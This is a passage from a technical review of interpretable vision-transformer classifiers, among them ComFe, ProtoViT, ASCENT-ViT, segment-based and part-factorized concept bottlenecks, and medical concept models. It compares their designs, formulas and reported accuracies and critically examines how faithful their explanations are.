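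The queries in ComFe (Component Features) stand for parts of the image. Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024), in *ComFe*, keep a DINOv2 backbone frozen and train a transformer decoder with two layers and five queries. For each image, the decoder turns the queries into five part vectors. A softmax over the five parts then divides each patch among them, so the parts compete for patches much as slots do. A second set of vectors, the class prototypes, is the same for every image. Each class has three of them, and an equal number represent background. The model compares the part vectors with these prototypes to estimate which class each part belongs to:

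Pr(class i | patch p) = Σⱼ Pr(part j | patch p) × Pr(class i | part j)

Suppose a model assigns a patch 0.9 to a wing part and 0.1 to a body part, and these parts indicate "crow" with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The patch's crow probability is then 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. The model uses the highest crow probability of any patch as the image's score, so it adds the contributions of parts within a patch but not across patches. If the best wing patch reaches 0.75 and the best body patch 0.40, the image scores 0.75 and the body patch adds nothing.

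The main losses are a binary cross-entropy on the class probabilities and a clustering loss that pulls the part vectors towards the patches. Three smaller terms keep the prototypes different from one another, keep each patch in the same part when the image's colours change, and require at least one part to indicate the right class. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points on three datasets. As with BotCL, accuracy is a poor measure of whether such terms improve the explanation.

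ComFe's parts have no names, but they are fairly consistent. On CUB, the first covers the head, the second the wings and tail, the third the body, and the last two the background. To illustrate a class prototype, ComFe shows the most similar parts from the training images. It uses only one of the three prototypes for most bird species, so the explanation often shows only that a part looks like the species, without separating one trait from another. ComFe also tends to treat birds' heads as uninformative, even though they often help to identify a bird, because one of its background prototypes has come to represent heads across species.

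Mannix and colleagues tested the faithfulness of ComFe's explanations by editing photographs of pets. When they removed regions that ComFe had marked as unimportant, its output stayed similar, and when they removed the important ones, it no longer predicted any class with confidence. They showed this on examples and did not test the explanations with people.

The ComFe paper also reports a problem that affects any model of this kind. In DINOv2, the patch tokens of a white plate differ depending on whether the plate holds churros or a burger. With some random seeds, ComFe learned to recognise dishes from such background patches. A map that highlights the plate would then correctly show which token the model used, but the information in that token came from the food.

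*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoViT, which uses the older idea of justifying a prediction by pointing to a similar training example. Each class has several prototypes, each made of up to K small vectors. Earlier prototypes usually covered a rectangle, which might contain a wing, a branch and some sky. ProtoViT's prototypes can change shape to follow a feature in each new image.

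The model first matches the prototype vector and patch with the highest cosine similarity and removes both from the search. It then looks for each next pair only among patches close to the last one, so the matched patches stay together. A learned switch can turn off vectors that a prototype does not need. The prototype's similarity is the sum over the remaining pairs, rescaled to make up for the missing ones. If K is 4 and three pairs remain, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the sum is 2.4 and the rescaled similarity is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2.

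ProtoViT uses a linear layer to compute each class score as a sum of prototype similarities, each multiplied by a fixed weight for that class. It is the only one of the four models whose class scores are exactly additive in the units it shows to the user. Its training combines classification with a cluster loss, which pulls image patches towards a prototype of the right class, and a separation loss, which pushes them away from prototypes of other classes. After training, ProtoViT replaces each prototype vector with the closest patch vector from the training images. Each prototype can then be shown as a real picture, although a person still has to decide what feature the picture represents.

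Here too, the location of a match can mislead, because the similarity between two patches depends partly on the rest of both images. Before comparing a patch with a prototype, ProtoViT subtracts the image's CLS token, which summarizes the whole image, from the patch token. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially without this step.

### The price in accuracy

The table compares three of the designs with more ordinary classifiers. Each pair of rows uses its own backbone, so only differences within a pair are informative.

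| Accuracy in per cent | CUB | Pets | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 83.8 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 89.3 |
| INTR, on DETR with ResNet-50 | 71.8 | 90.4 | 72.5 | 86.8 |
| Frozen DINO, linear head | 78.6 | 92.4 | 82.4 | – |
| Frozen DINO, Prompt-CAM | 71.9 | 87.6 | 77.0 | – |
| Frozen small DINOv2, linear head | 88.1 | 95.1 | – | 81.6 |
| Frozen small DINOv2, ComFe | 87.6 | 94.6 | – | 91.1 |

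INTR's 12-point loss on CUB is the largest. Paul and colleagues suspect that the model struggles with small birds and complex backgrounds, because it trailed by only 1.1 points on another bird dataset with closely cropped photographs. It led by 9.2 points on a fish dataset. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the class queries, since INTR also has extra transformer layers and DETR's object detection training.

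Prompt-CAM offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the same frozen backbone as the linear head. It scores 6.7 points lower than the linear head on CUB, but has about twelve times as many trainable parameters, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the gap. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the gap to Prompt-CAM's need to find visible traits. In several photographs that only the linear head classified correctly, the distinguishing trait was barely visible, as when a grosbeak's pose hid its red breast. The linear head could still use the bird's outline or the background. These examples fit the explanation, but they do not show that hidden traits account for most of the gap.

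They also argue that any model suited to this kind of analysis must have less freedom and will therefore lose accuracy. ComFe's results are evidence against this as a general rule. It trails the linear head by half a point on CUB but beats it by 9.5 points on cars, and it scores 83.0 per cent on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, against 81.1 for the linear head. However, ComFe adds about 8 million parameters and uses the patch tokens, while the linear head uses only the CLS token, so an ordinary head with the same inputs and size might do as well or better.

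Ma and colleagues report that ProtoViT is generally more accurate than earlier prototype-based models. Unlike Prompt-CAM and ComFe, it also trains the backbone, so its accuracy depends on that training as well as on the choice of head.

### One blackbird, three explanations

In this hypothetical example, INTR or Prompt-CAM, ProtoViT and the Concept Transformer all correctly classify a photograph of a Red-winged Blackbird with its red wing patch visible. In each case, the evidence is on the wing. The numbers below are invented.

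| | Class query | Prototype | Named concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A map for "Red-winged Blackbird" with a bright spot on the wing | The wing next to a similar wing from a training photograph | The words "wing colour: red", with a score and a map |
| Source of the meaning | The class label; the user infers the trait | The training photograph; the user infers what the wings share | Human annotations of wing colour |
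| Contribution to the class score | No exact figure in the full model | Similarity 3.2 × weight 1.5 = 4.8 | Relevance 0.2 × weight 6 = 1.2 |

In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) sort explanations by the form in which users see them. A class query gives an attention map, a prototype gives an example, and a named concept gives a unit of meaning in words.

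The forms differ in what the user must work out. The map does not distinguish the wing's colour from its shape, so someone who knows little about blackbirds may not learn which trait counted. The training photograph narrows this down, but two wings can be alike in colour, texture, pose or lighting, and the similarity score does not separate these. The words "wing colour: red" are the most specific but also the easiest to believe without checking. They will be wrong if the unit has learned to recognise the species from its outline. A map or photograph avoids this error because it does not identify colour as the trait that counted.

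A named concept also lets the user replace its predicted score with the known true value. With a prototype, the user can only delete a bad match, and a class query has no separate score for the trait. But class queries and prototypes can learn a useful trait that nobody thought to list. Designs that take their concepts from text are meant to provide named concepts without annotations.

### Rules that people can apply

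It is still unclear how the four designs compare, because their published results use different backbones and tests. *AtomEx*, by Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), discusses ComFe and ProtoViT as related work but does not test them against its own method. The published ProtoViT models cover only birds and cars, whereas the AtomEx experiments use ImageNet. A newly trained ProtoViT would also be a different classifier from the frozen vision transformer that AtomEx aims to explain.

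AtomEx explains one class of that network at a time. It assigns every patch to one of twenty learned groups, ten of which are for discarding irrelevant regions. Each group adds a fixed number of points if it covers a large enough share of the image, and the image counts as a member of the class if the total reaches a threshold. In one example, a school bus scored 14 points against a threshold of 5, while an ambulance scored only 2, for its wheels. People name the groups by looking at examples, as with BotCL's concepts.

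The rule uses only the areas of the groups, so no other image features can affect the decision. INTR and Prompt-CAM do not meet this standard because their class vectors carry image features as well as attention, and so do ComFe's part vectors. ProtoViT comes closer because its last layer receives only similarity scores.

AtomEx's scorecards are separate models that imitate the network, so Rudin's objection to explanations after the fact applies to them. Across twenty random ImageNet classes, they agreed with the network 98.4 per cent of the time, giving equal weight to members and non-members of each class. But most of the non-members were easy cases. When the network rejected images from the five most similar classes, the scorecards rejected only 62 per cent of them. When an edit to an image changed the network's decision, the scorecards' decision rarely changed too.

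Tredowicz and colleagues then tested whether people could use the scorecards. For each of three classes, participants studied a card with six solved examples and predicted the network's yes-or-no answer for eight new photographs. They were right 60.4 per cent of the time, slightly above chance. This test is more demanding than asking whether a highlighted region contains an orange belly, because it measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers. On photographs where the scorecard and the network disagreed, participants mostly followed the scorecard, and only 30.0 per cent of their predictions matched the network's answer.

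## Concepts tied to image regions and scales, 2025

A vision transformer divides every image into patches of one size, but the areas that show different concepts vary in size. A bird's eye may fill a corner of one patch, while its wing covers twenty. Two designs from 2025 link concepts to image areas of different sizes. ASCENT-ViT adds features computed at several scales, and a segment-based concept bottleneck replaces the patches with outlined regions, such as the bird or the water behind it.

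### Three scales in one patch token

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, keep the final step of the Concept Transformer but change the patch tokens that enter it. They argue that vision transformers handle changes in size poorly and that convolutional networks handle them better, so their model runs a small convolutional network beside the transformer. This network produces three grids of features, at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's width, with the finest suited to details such as an eye and the coarsest to larger regions such as a whole body. For an image 224 pixels wide, the grids measure 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7, or 1,029 positions in total.

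The next step mixes these features into the patch tokens. Ordinary cross-attention would compare every patch token with all 1,029 positions. ASCENT-ViT uses deformable attention, a method from object detection that reads only a few of them. For each patch, the module starts from the patch's own place in each grid, then uses learned offsets to choose four nearby or distant points to sample. With three grids, each of the 16 attention heads reads 12 positions and adds up what it finds there, using learned weights. If s is the combined result and z_q the original patch token, the new token is

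z = norm(z_q + ψ · I · s)

Here norm rescales the vector, I is a learned vector that weights each feature of s, and ψ is a constant the researchers choose for each dataset (1 for CUB). The entries of I start at 0.01, so the convolutional features have little influence at first and gain more only if they prove useful during training. Sinha and colleagues report that a large ψ lets these features dominate the tokens, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

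The new tokens then provide the queries for attention over concepts. This attention step keeps the Concept Transformer's separate modules for local and whole-image concepts and applies an explanation loss to the local ones.

This mixing makes the maps harder to interpret. The offsets are learned, so the token for a patch on the wing may contain features sampled from the head. High attention on that patch shows which token the model used, but some of the evidence may have come from elsewhere on the bird.

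### What the model receives at test time

The Concept Transformer takes its keys from concept embeddings that are the same for every image. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang's *ASCENT-ViT* takes them from C, defined as the human-annotated concepts of the input image. The formula for inference also uses C as an input, but neither the paper nor its appendix explains what C contains for a new image, and the published version doesn't link to any code.

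C could be a fixed list of one-hot vectors, one per concept, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying such a vector by a learned matrix selects one row of the matrix, so each concept would have the same embedding in every image, and the model would need no annotations after training. Sinha and colleagues do describe the concepts as one-hot, and they say their concept module is similar to that of Rigotti and colleagues.

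If C instead holds the annotations of the test image, the reported accuracy would apply only to photographs that people have annotated, and any new image would need annotating before the model could be used on it. A comparison with a plain transformer, which receives only the photograph, would be unfair, because annotations such as a red wing patch and a black belly already rule out most of the 200 bird species. The concept maps would also be less impressive, since a cyst is easier to find when the input already indicates that one is present. Comparisons between versions of ASCENT-ViT would still be fair, because each version would receive the same annotations.

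The fixed list seems more likely, because concept attention adds 1.5 percentage points on CUB, and a module that received each test bird's true attributes would probably gain far more. The intervention experiment is evidence against it, because the experiment edits the whole-image part of C, and a fixed list contains nothing about the image to edit. The accuracy figures below remain provisional until someone confirms that the list is fixed.

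### Against a plain transformer

Rigotti and colleagues did not compare their module with an ordinary classifier head on the same backbone. Sinha and colleagues made this comparison in an ablation that adds the parts of their model one at a time to ViT-Base, the smallest standard vision transformer. AWA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Accuracy in per cent, single run | CUB | AWA2 |
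|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-Base | 82.91 | 61.7 |
| With concept attention | 84.41 | 62.1 |
| With concept attention and convolutional features | 85.17 | 62.7 |
| Full model, with deformable attention | 85.73 | 63.4 |

On CUB, concept attention beats the plain transformer by 1.5 points and the full model beats it by 2.8. A concept layer therefore need not reduce accuracy on this dataset, at least when it is trained with annotations. The comparison calls for caution, however, because the plain transformer learns from species labels alone. Sinha and colleagues also did not test the convolutional features with an ordinary classifier head, so the full model's additional 1.3 points may have little to do with concepts.

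On AWA2, the full model leads concept attention by 1.3 points in a single run, but both average 62.3 per cent over three random seeds. On CUB, the lead remains over three seeds, with the full model averaging 85.7 per cent and concept attention 84.4 per cent. The plain transformer has no three-seed average.

On aPY, the dataset of everyday objects, the gains are too small to interpret. An ordinary head on ViT-Large scored 81.3 per cent, and concept attention scored 81.9 with or without the additional scales.

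### How many annotated pixels the maps recover

To judge the concept maps, Sinha and colleagues use the pixel true positive rate. It is the share of annotated concept pixels that the model's attention also marks:

recovered share = annotated pixels marked by the model / all annotated pixels

If annotators marked 100 pixels as wing and the model marks 80 of them, the share is 80 per cent. Pixels that the model marks by mistake do not affect the score, so broad maps can score high as well as accurate ones. A map that covered the entire photograph would score 100 per cent.

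Each cell in the table gives the figure for concept attention alone, then the one for the full model, both averaged over three seeds.

| Per cent | CUB accuracy | CUB pixels recovered | AWA2 pixels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 84.4 → 85.7 | 82.3 → 83.9 | 64.0 → 64.1 |
| ViT-Large | 86.3 → 87.3 | 83.6 → 87.2 | 68.0 → 73.1 |
| Swin | 85.7 → 85.7 | 82.3 → 83.4 | 67.8 → 69.7 |

The improvement is clearest with ViT-Large, at 3.7 points on CUB and 5.1 on AWA2. Part of it could come from broader maps, since according to the appendix, the background-suppression method, which follows Rigotti and colleagues, leaves some background pixels marked as important. The paper doesn't report corresponding figures for false positives on CUB or AWA2.

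Swin's accuracy barely improves. Sinha and colleagues say Swin needs scale features less because it already behaves like a convolutional network. That explanation fits the result, although ViT-Base, which lacks those features, showed no gain in recovered pixels on AWA2.

The datasets also differ in their annotations, although the score measures plausibility on both. For CUB, people marked body parts with points. For AWA2, Sinha and colleagues used Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline ten selected concepts, so the AWA2 score measures agreement with another network.

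On kidney scans, the paper reports pixel accuracy, which counts false alarms. With ViT-Large, accuracy rose from 94.3 to 95.8 per cent, but the spread between random seeds was about 2 points.

### Size and corrections

On ViT-Base, concept attention accounts for about 2 per cent of the model's parameters and the full set of modules for 2.4 per cent. On ViT-Large, each accounts for 1 per cent or less.

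The appendix also reports an intervention test that counts how many misclassified images the model gets right after someone corrects their concepts. On CUB, AWA2 and handwritten digits, the full model did better than a standard concept bottleneck. Concept attention without the scale features did worse than the bottleneck, which surprised Sinha and colleagues.

Users can correct only whole-image concepts. They can change "size: small" but not "wing colour: black", even though local concepts contain most of the detail that separates similar birds. The labels can also be imprecise. An earlier version of the paper, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang's *Leveraging Scale-aware Representations for improved Concept-Representation Alignment in ViTs* (2025), shows a correctly classified bird for which both "leg colour: grey" and "leg colour: black" count as correct, so a person correcting that bird's concepts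 would have no single right answer to enter.

### From patches to segments

The segment-based bottleneck of October 2025 needs no human concept annotations. It treats an image as a collection of regions and estimates how much each region supports each class. The idea comes from multiple-instance learning, in which one label covers a whole bag of items, as when a pathologist labels a tissue image without marking individual cells. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) combined the items in a bag using learned attention weights, so that the weights would also indicate how much each item contributed.

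Three pretrained models prepare the regions in advance. CLIP picks the concepts from a list that best match the image, an object detector draws boxes around each of them, and Segment Anything outlines what is inside the boxes. The classifier then works in three steps:

1. A backbone turns each segment i into a feature vector, and a linear layer turns that vector into a list of concept activations zᵢ. A training loss keeps these activations close to CLIP's own scores for the segment.
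2. A linear classifier with weights w and a constant b gives each segment a score for each class c, gᵢ꜀ = w꜀ · zᵢ + b꜀.
3. Attention gives each segment a weight αᵢ꜀ for each class, with the weights for a class adding up to one, and the class score is Σᵢ αᵢ꜀ gᵢ꜀.

Suppose an image has two segments, a bird and the sea behind it, and their scores for "waterbird" are 2 and 4. If the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the class score is 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, and two thirds of it comes from the bird. Each segment's score gᵢ꜀ is a sum over concepts, so a user can split the bird's share further between concepts such as "webbed feet" and "long neck". The attention weights differ between classes, so the sea might have much more weight for "waterbird" than for "landbird".

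The table compares the model with an ordinary linear head on the same kind of CLIP backbone and with the best result among the other concept bottlenecks tested.

| Accuracy in per cent | ImageNet | Places365 | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 80.2 | 55.1 | 81.0 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| Segment model | 78.5 | 51.2 | 77.4 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| Best other concept bottleneck | 79.5 | 55.1 | 79.5 | 96.0 | 82.1 |

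The segment model trails the linear head on every dataset, by 1.1 to 3.9 points, and outperforms the other bottlenecks only on CIFAR-100. Its backbone was also fine-tuned for a few epochs on each dataset, while the linear head uses frozen features, so the segments may reduce performance somewhat more than these gaps suggest.

### When the background misleads

Segments should help most when a model is likely to rely on the wrong part of the picture. The Waterbirds dataset tests for this with images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can do well by recognising the background. The usual measure is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

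An ordinary classifier scored 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent in the worst group. The segment model scored 72.0 per cent in the worst group, where the background is misleading, but only 85.7 per cent on average. The best worst-group score among the other concept bottlenecks was 65.1 per cent. Methods designed only for robustness did much better, with up to 92.9 per cent in the worst group and 94.2 per cent on average, but they do not provide concepts. The segment model did not learn from labels of the four groups, although the researchers used such labels to choose its settings.

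A further check on 1,000 test images shows that the background still has some influence. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5 to 78.1 per cent when only the segmented regions were visible, and fell to 30.3 per cent when only the rest of the picture was.

### A path around the concepts

In the standard version, the attention weights come from each segment's full feature vector, while the class scores come from its concept activations. The image can therefore affect the prediction without going through the concepts. In the earlier example, the bird and the sea have scores of 2 and 4 for "waterbird". If another photograph has the same concept activations, but some unnamed feature, perhaps the texture of the sea, shifts the attention weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the class score rises from 2.4 to 3.6. The explanation does not include the feature that caused this increase, and correcting the concept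 activations would not remove its effect.

An ablation removes this path by computing the attention from the concept activations alone. Two images with the same activations in their segments must then receive the same prediction. The table shows the results of this ablation and other changes to the model on Waterbirds over three runs.

| Per cent | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Attention reads full features | 85.38 | 71.29 |
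| Attention reads only concept activations | 85.35 | 72.17 |
| No loss tying activations to CLIP's concepts | 85.26 | 71.98 |
| Equal weight for every segment | 82.05 | 66.50 |
| Whole image as a single segment | 85.05 | 68.69 |

Restricting the attention does not measurably lower the worst-group scores, which vary by about a point between runs. The robustness on Waterbirds evidently does not depend on information that bypasses the concepts, so a designer can use the stricter model without a measurable loss of robustness.

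However, the ablation covers only Waterbirds, an easy case because a list of several hundred concepts has ample room for whatever separates its two classes. CUB has 200 classes, many of them nearly identical, so unnamed features could help a classifier more there. The ablation does not test accuracy on CUB or ImageNet under the stricter rule, nor does it address ordinary leakage through the activations themselves.

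The third row of the table shows that the model does just as well without the concept loss, when nothing ties the activation called "webbed feet" to webbed feet. Its robustness therefore doesn't come from the concept names.

Similarly, a deletion test on CUB evaluated the model's regions but not the concept names attached to them. When the researchers kept only the segment that contributed most, the prediction stayed the same for 90.5 per cent of images, compared with 84.8 per cent for the largest segment and 68.2 per cent for a random one. Ranking the segments by attention alone, without concept scores, also gave 90.5 per cent. The test is good evidence that the model uses the regions it highlights. Checked against CUB's own attributes, the model's ranked concepts had a mean average precision of 18.4 per cent (100 would put every true attribute first), compared with 11.2 per cent for random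 rankings.

### One body part for each concept

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, June 2026) builds the link between concept and image region into the architecture. Each of 12 body parts has one learned query, which gathers a single vector from the patch tokens of a frozen DINOv3 backbone. A fixed table assigns 293 of CUB's 312 attributes to a part, so the score for "wing colour: black" can use only the wing vector. The other 19 attributes describe size and shape and use a separate query for the whole bird.

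The attention of part p to patch n starts from the score

qₚ · kₙ / √d + log gₙ − ‖xₙ − μₚ‖² / (2σₚ²)

The first term is the usual match between query and key. In the second, gₙ is a learned estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the patch belongs to the bird. Adding its logarithm before the softmax multiplies the patch's weight by gₙ. The third term lowers the score of patches far from μₚ, the expected position of the part. The spread σₚ starts at 5 patches, so a patch 10 away from the expected position initially has its weight multiplied by e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Without this term, the queries tend to cluster near the middle of the bird, because nothing assigns one to the beak and another to the tail.

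The architecture guarantees that a wing concept uses the vector called "wing", but whether that vector comes from the wing in the image depends on a loss. This loss pulls the centre of each part's attention towards a point marked by a person. Ramachandram varied the number of training images with such points and measured pointing accuracy, which is how often the most attended patch lies within one patch of the marked part.

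| Training images with marked parts | Species accuracy (per cent) | Pointing accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 | 8.0 |
| 27 | 88.5 | 52.8 |
| 54 | 88.7 | 60.1 |
| 539 | 88.8 | 67.0 |
| 5,394 | 88.9 | 70.4 |

With no marked images, the model still identifies 86.4 per cent of the birds, but its "wing" and "beak" queries almost never point at wings and beaks. Marking only 27 images, half a per cent of the training set, raises pointing accuracy to three quarters of its maximum, whereas ASCENT-ViT relied on locations throughout the training set.

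The model can attend to the correct image region and still predict concepts incorrectly. For one Tennessee Warbler, it got three concepts wrong, each with a predicted probability of at least 0.97, while its attention was on the correct body part. The model's structure helps with diagnosis here, since the mistake must lie in how it evaluated the part's features.

Leakage also remains. When Ramachandram trained the classifier separately, on frozen concept scores, species accuracy dropped from 89.0 to 77.1 per cent. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts eliminated almost all of the separately trained model's accuracy but barely affected the jointly trained one. Ramachandram concludes that joint training encodes extra information about the species in the exact value of each score. The method also suits only images with one object in a fairly standard pose, because each part needs an expected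 position.

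## Medical images, 2025 to 2026

Doctors diagnose from named signs. They often check a mole for melanoma using the ABCDE rule, which covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. A model that predicts such signs before making a diagnosis lets its user check and correct them in familiar terms. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, used one pretrained model to predict the signs of a skin lesion and a language model to derive the diagnosis from them. They found that correcting wrongly predicted signs improved the diagnosis.

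The main obstacle is the shortage of annotated medical images. ASCENT-ViT, whose tests included kidney scans, learns from images with marked locations. The Stable Vision Concept Transformer instead takes its concepts from a language model. ViConEx-Med needs only labels for whole images, and DDxBasis discovers concepts while it learns to diagnose.

### Concept scores beside image features

In *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025) started with a vision transformer already trained for the diagnosis. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For the eosinophil, a white blood cell, the answers included "eosinophilic granules", which help identify it, and "a cell membrane", which every cell has. Filters then removed long phrases,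 near-copies of the class names, duplicates and concepts that CLIP rarely detected. The number of concepts left ranged from 21 for lung scans to 82 for blood cells.

A learned matrix W_c turns the image features f into one score per concept. To train it without labels, Hu and colleagues compare each concept's scores across the training images with CLIP's scores for how well the same images fit the concept's name, and adjust the matrix until the two patterns match. Despite the model's name, all of its attention is inside the backbone, and the concepts have no attention maps because they do not attend to patches.

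Scores of this kind can be unreliable for medical terms. *DDxBasis* tested two medical counterparts of CLIP using AUROC, the chance that an image with a feature scores higher than one without it (0.5 is random guessing). Only 5 of 22 skin terms and 4 of 30 bone marrow terms reached 0.7.

In a concept bottleneck, the final layer would receive only the concept scores. Hu and colleagues argue that this wastes information in the image, so they give the final layer the image features as well:

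class scores = W₁f + W₂(W_c f) = (W₁ + W₂W_c) f

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the image features. The concept scores therefore add no information, and the prediction does not depend on them if W₂ is zero.

The formula also does not determine how much the concepts contribute to the class score. Suppose a model has one image feature, with value 2, and one concept score that is always half the feature's value, here 1. Weights of 3 on the feature and 0 on the concept give a class score of 6. Weights of 1 and 4 also give 6. The two models give the same score for every image, but the concept contributes nothing in the first and two thirds of the score in the second. Training includes a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, which selects one of these solutions without measuring how much the concept matters.

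Hu and colleagues tested the model on four datasets. The smoothing in the table is the step that stabilises the explanations, described below.

| Accuracy in per cent | Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Lung scans (Covid19-CT) | Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | Retinal scans (OCT2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 99.1 | 81.6 | 97.1 | 99.7 |
| Concept scores only | 93.6 | 79.8 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
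| Concept scores only, with smoothing | 94.3 | 79.9 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| Concept scores and image features, with smoothing | 99.1 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 99.5 |

The full model comes within 0.3 points of the black-box baseline, as expected from the algebra. It scores 1.5 to 4.7 points higher than the smoothed model that uses only concept scores, and the gain comes from the path around the concepts. Hu and colleagues do not measure how much of each class score passes through the concepts. *DDxBasis* measured this for another concept bottleneck with an added path, which carried 35 to 79 per cent of the margin behind the decisions on chest x-rays.

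A few interventions show that the concepts have some influence on the diagnosis. For one lung scan, correcting the concept scores changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and introducing errors into the scores made a correct diagnosis wrong. These examples do not show how often a correction would help.

The skin accuracies look too high. The best published models reach a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of only 85 to 88 per cent on the official test images for the same collection. Hu and colleagues copied images of rare classes to even out the dataset. If they did so before splitting off the test images, some test images would also be in the training set. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the scores.

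### Explanations that survive noise

A concept explanation is of little use in a clinic if slight noise in the scan changes it. Hu and colleagues call a model stable if every change to the input up to size R leaves a set share of its k strongest concepts the same and barely moves its predicted probabilities. This share, or overlap, is 0.8 if four of the five strongest concepts remain.

Their method adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images. The concept scores come from the restored input, and the model repeats the procedure several times. The added noise drowns out the small difference between a scan and a slightly altered copy. If the noise has variance σ², a standard measure of how far apart the two noisy inputs are, the Rényi divergence, is at most

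αR² / (2σ²)

where α is a constant that belongs to the measure. No later processing step can increase the divergence. To protect against changes twice as large, σ has to double too, and stronger noise is more likely to erase small details that a doctor needs.

The stability proof applies this bound to the concept scores as if they were probabilities, but scores from a linear layer can be negative and need not add up to one. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

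Hu and colleagues altered the images to mislead the model, by up to 10/255 of the brightness range. They divided the size of the resulting change in the concept scores by the size of the original scores. On skin images, smoothing reduced this ratio from 0.46 to 0.17. On lung scans, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.71, so the explanations still changed a great deal. When GPT-3 generated two new concept lists for the skin images, the ratios with smoothing were 0.33 and 0.26, which suggests that stability depends partly on the list.

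Hu and colleagues treat stability as part of faithfulness, but a model that listed the same concepts for every scan would be perfectly stable, whatever its predictions were based on.

### ViConEx-Med: a score and a map for each sign

ViConEx-Med predicts signs and their locations, but not diseases. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) present it as a triage tool for use before diagnosis, so they report no diagnostic accuracy.

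Each concept has a visual token, which the model learns during training, and a text token. The text token is a vector that MedImageInsight, a medical network for images and text, produces from a description written by ChatGPT. In the first layers of the transformer, only the patch tokens exchange information. In the middle layers, the text tokens gather information from the patches, and in the last layers, the visual tokens do the same. The full version also adds each concept's text token to its visual token.

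The model computes three scores for each concept. Two are the averages of the numbers in the concept's visual and text tokens, and the third is the highest value in a map calculated from the patch tokens. Training compares each score with a label for whether the concept is present anywhere in the image. For the final prediction, the model averages the three scores and applies a sigmoid.

A fourth loss penalises similarity between the visual tokens of different concepts to make them attend to different places. This suits colours better than signs that can overlap, because each place usually has only one colour.

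To draw a concept's map, the model adds the attention maps of the concept's two tokens and multiplies the result by the patch map. It then spreads the values between related patches and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The map therefore doesn't show how much each area contributed to the score. If the visual token draws on an area where the patch map is close to zero, that area looks dark even though it affected the score. The rescaling also gives every map a brightest point, even when the concept is absent.

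The table compares the full version with a plain vision transformer trained to predict the same concepts. Overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the map and the human annotation, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Per cent | Plain transformer: concept accuracy | ViConEx-Med: concept accuracy | ViConEx-Med: overlap | Best other concept model: overlap |
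|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, colours | 87.2 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Derm7pt, colours | 85.8 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| PH², colours | 86.5 | 84.9 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| ISIC 2018, skin structures | 88.0 | 88.2 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| DDR, retinal lesions | 68.4 | 70.3 | 40.2 | 38.2 |

ViConEx-Med's concept accuracy stays within two points of the plain transformer's, although a ResNet-50 beat both on the retinal images with 73.0 per cent. On SynSkin, a set of 10,015 artificial lesions that Patrício and colleagues created, ViConEx-Med and the plain transformer both scored above 99 per cent.

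These accuracies are misleadingly high because many of the signs are rare. In ISIC 2018, streaks appear in only 183 of 3,694 images. Always guessing the more common answer for each of the five structures would be right about 81 per cent of the time, so 88.2 per cent is a modest improvement. AUROC is less sensitive to this imbalance. On PH², ViConEx-Med scored 0.60 and the plain transformer 0.86, though the test set has only 21 images.

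ViConEx-Med's maps match the annotations better than those of the other concept models on four of the five real datasets. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, although Patrício and colleagues made the annotation masks for the three colour datasets themselves. They also tested faithfulness by removing the most highlighted parts of the images. On their measure, where lower is better, ViConEx-Med averaged 0.39 across the datasets and the strongest competitor 0.53. The brightest point of the map fell inside the annotated region 53 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the competitor. Both tests covered only concepts that the model had predicted correctly, so they don't assess the maps behind its mistakes.

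### DDxBasis: evidence that adds up exactly

*DDxBasis* presents a classifier whose explanations take the form of a differential diagnosis, which weighs the findings that separate the most likely disease from its alternatives. Its backbone is a frozen DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained on natural images. At each of the twelve layers, twelve slots compete for the patch tokens and divide the image into regions, which gives 144 concepts. BotCL, by comparison, learns its concepts from a single layer.

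For each region, the model records the average of the features and also how they vary together. The variation preserves texture, such as the pattern inside a cell nucleus, which an average would blur. A gate then gives each concept u a value gᵤ between 0 and 1 for how clearly its pattern is present. The score of class k is

score of class k = Σᵤ gᵤWᵤₖ + bₖ

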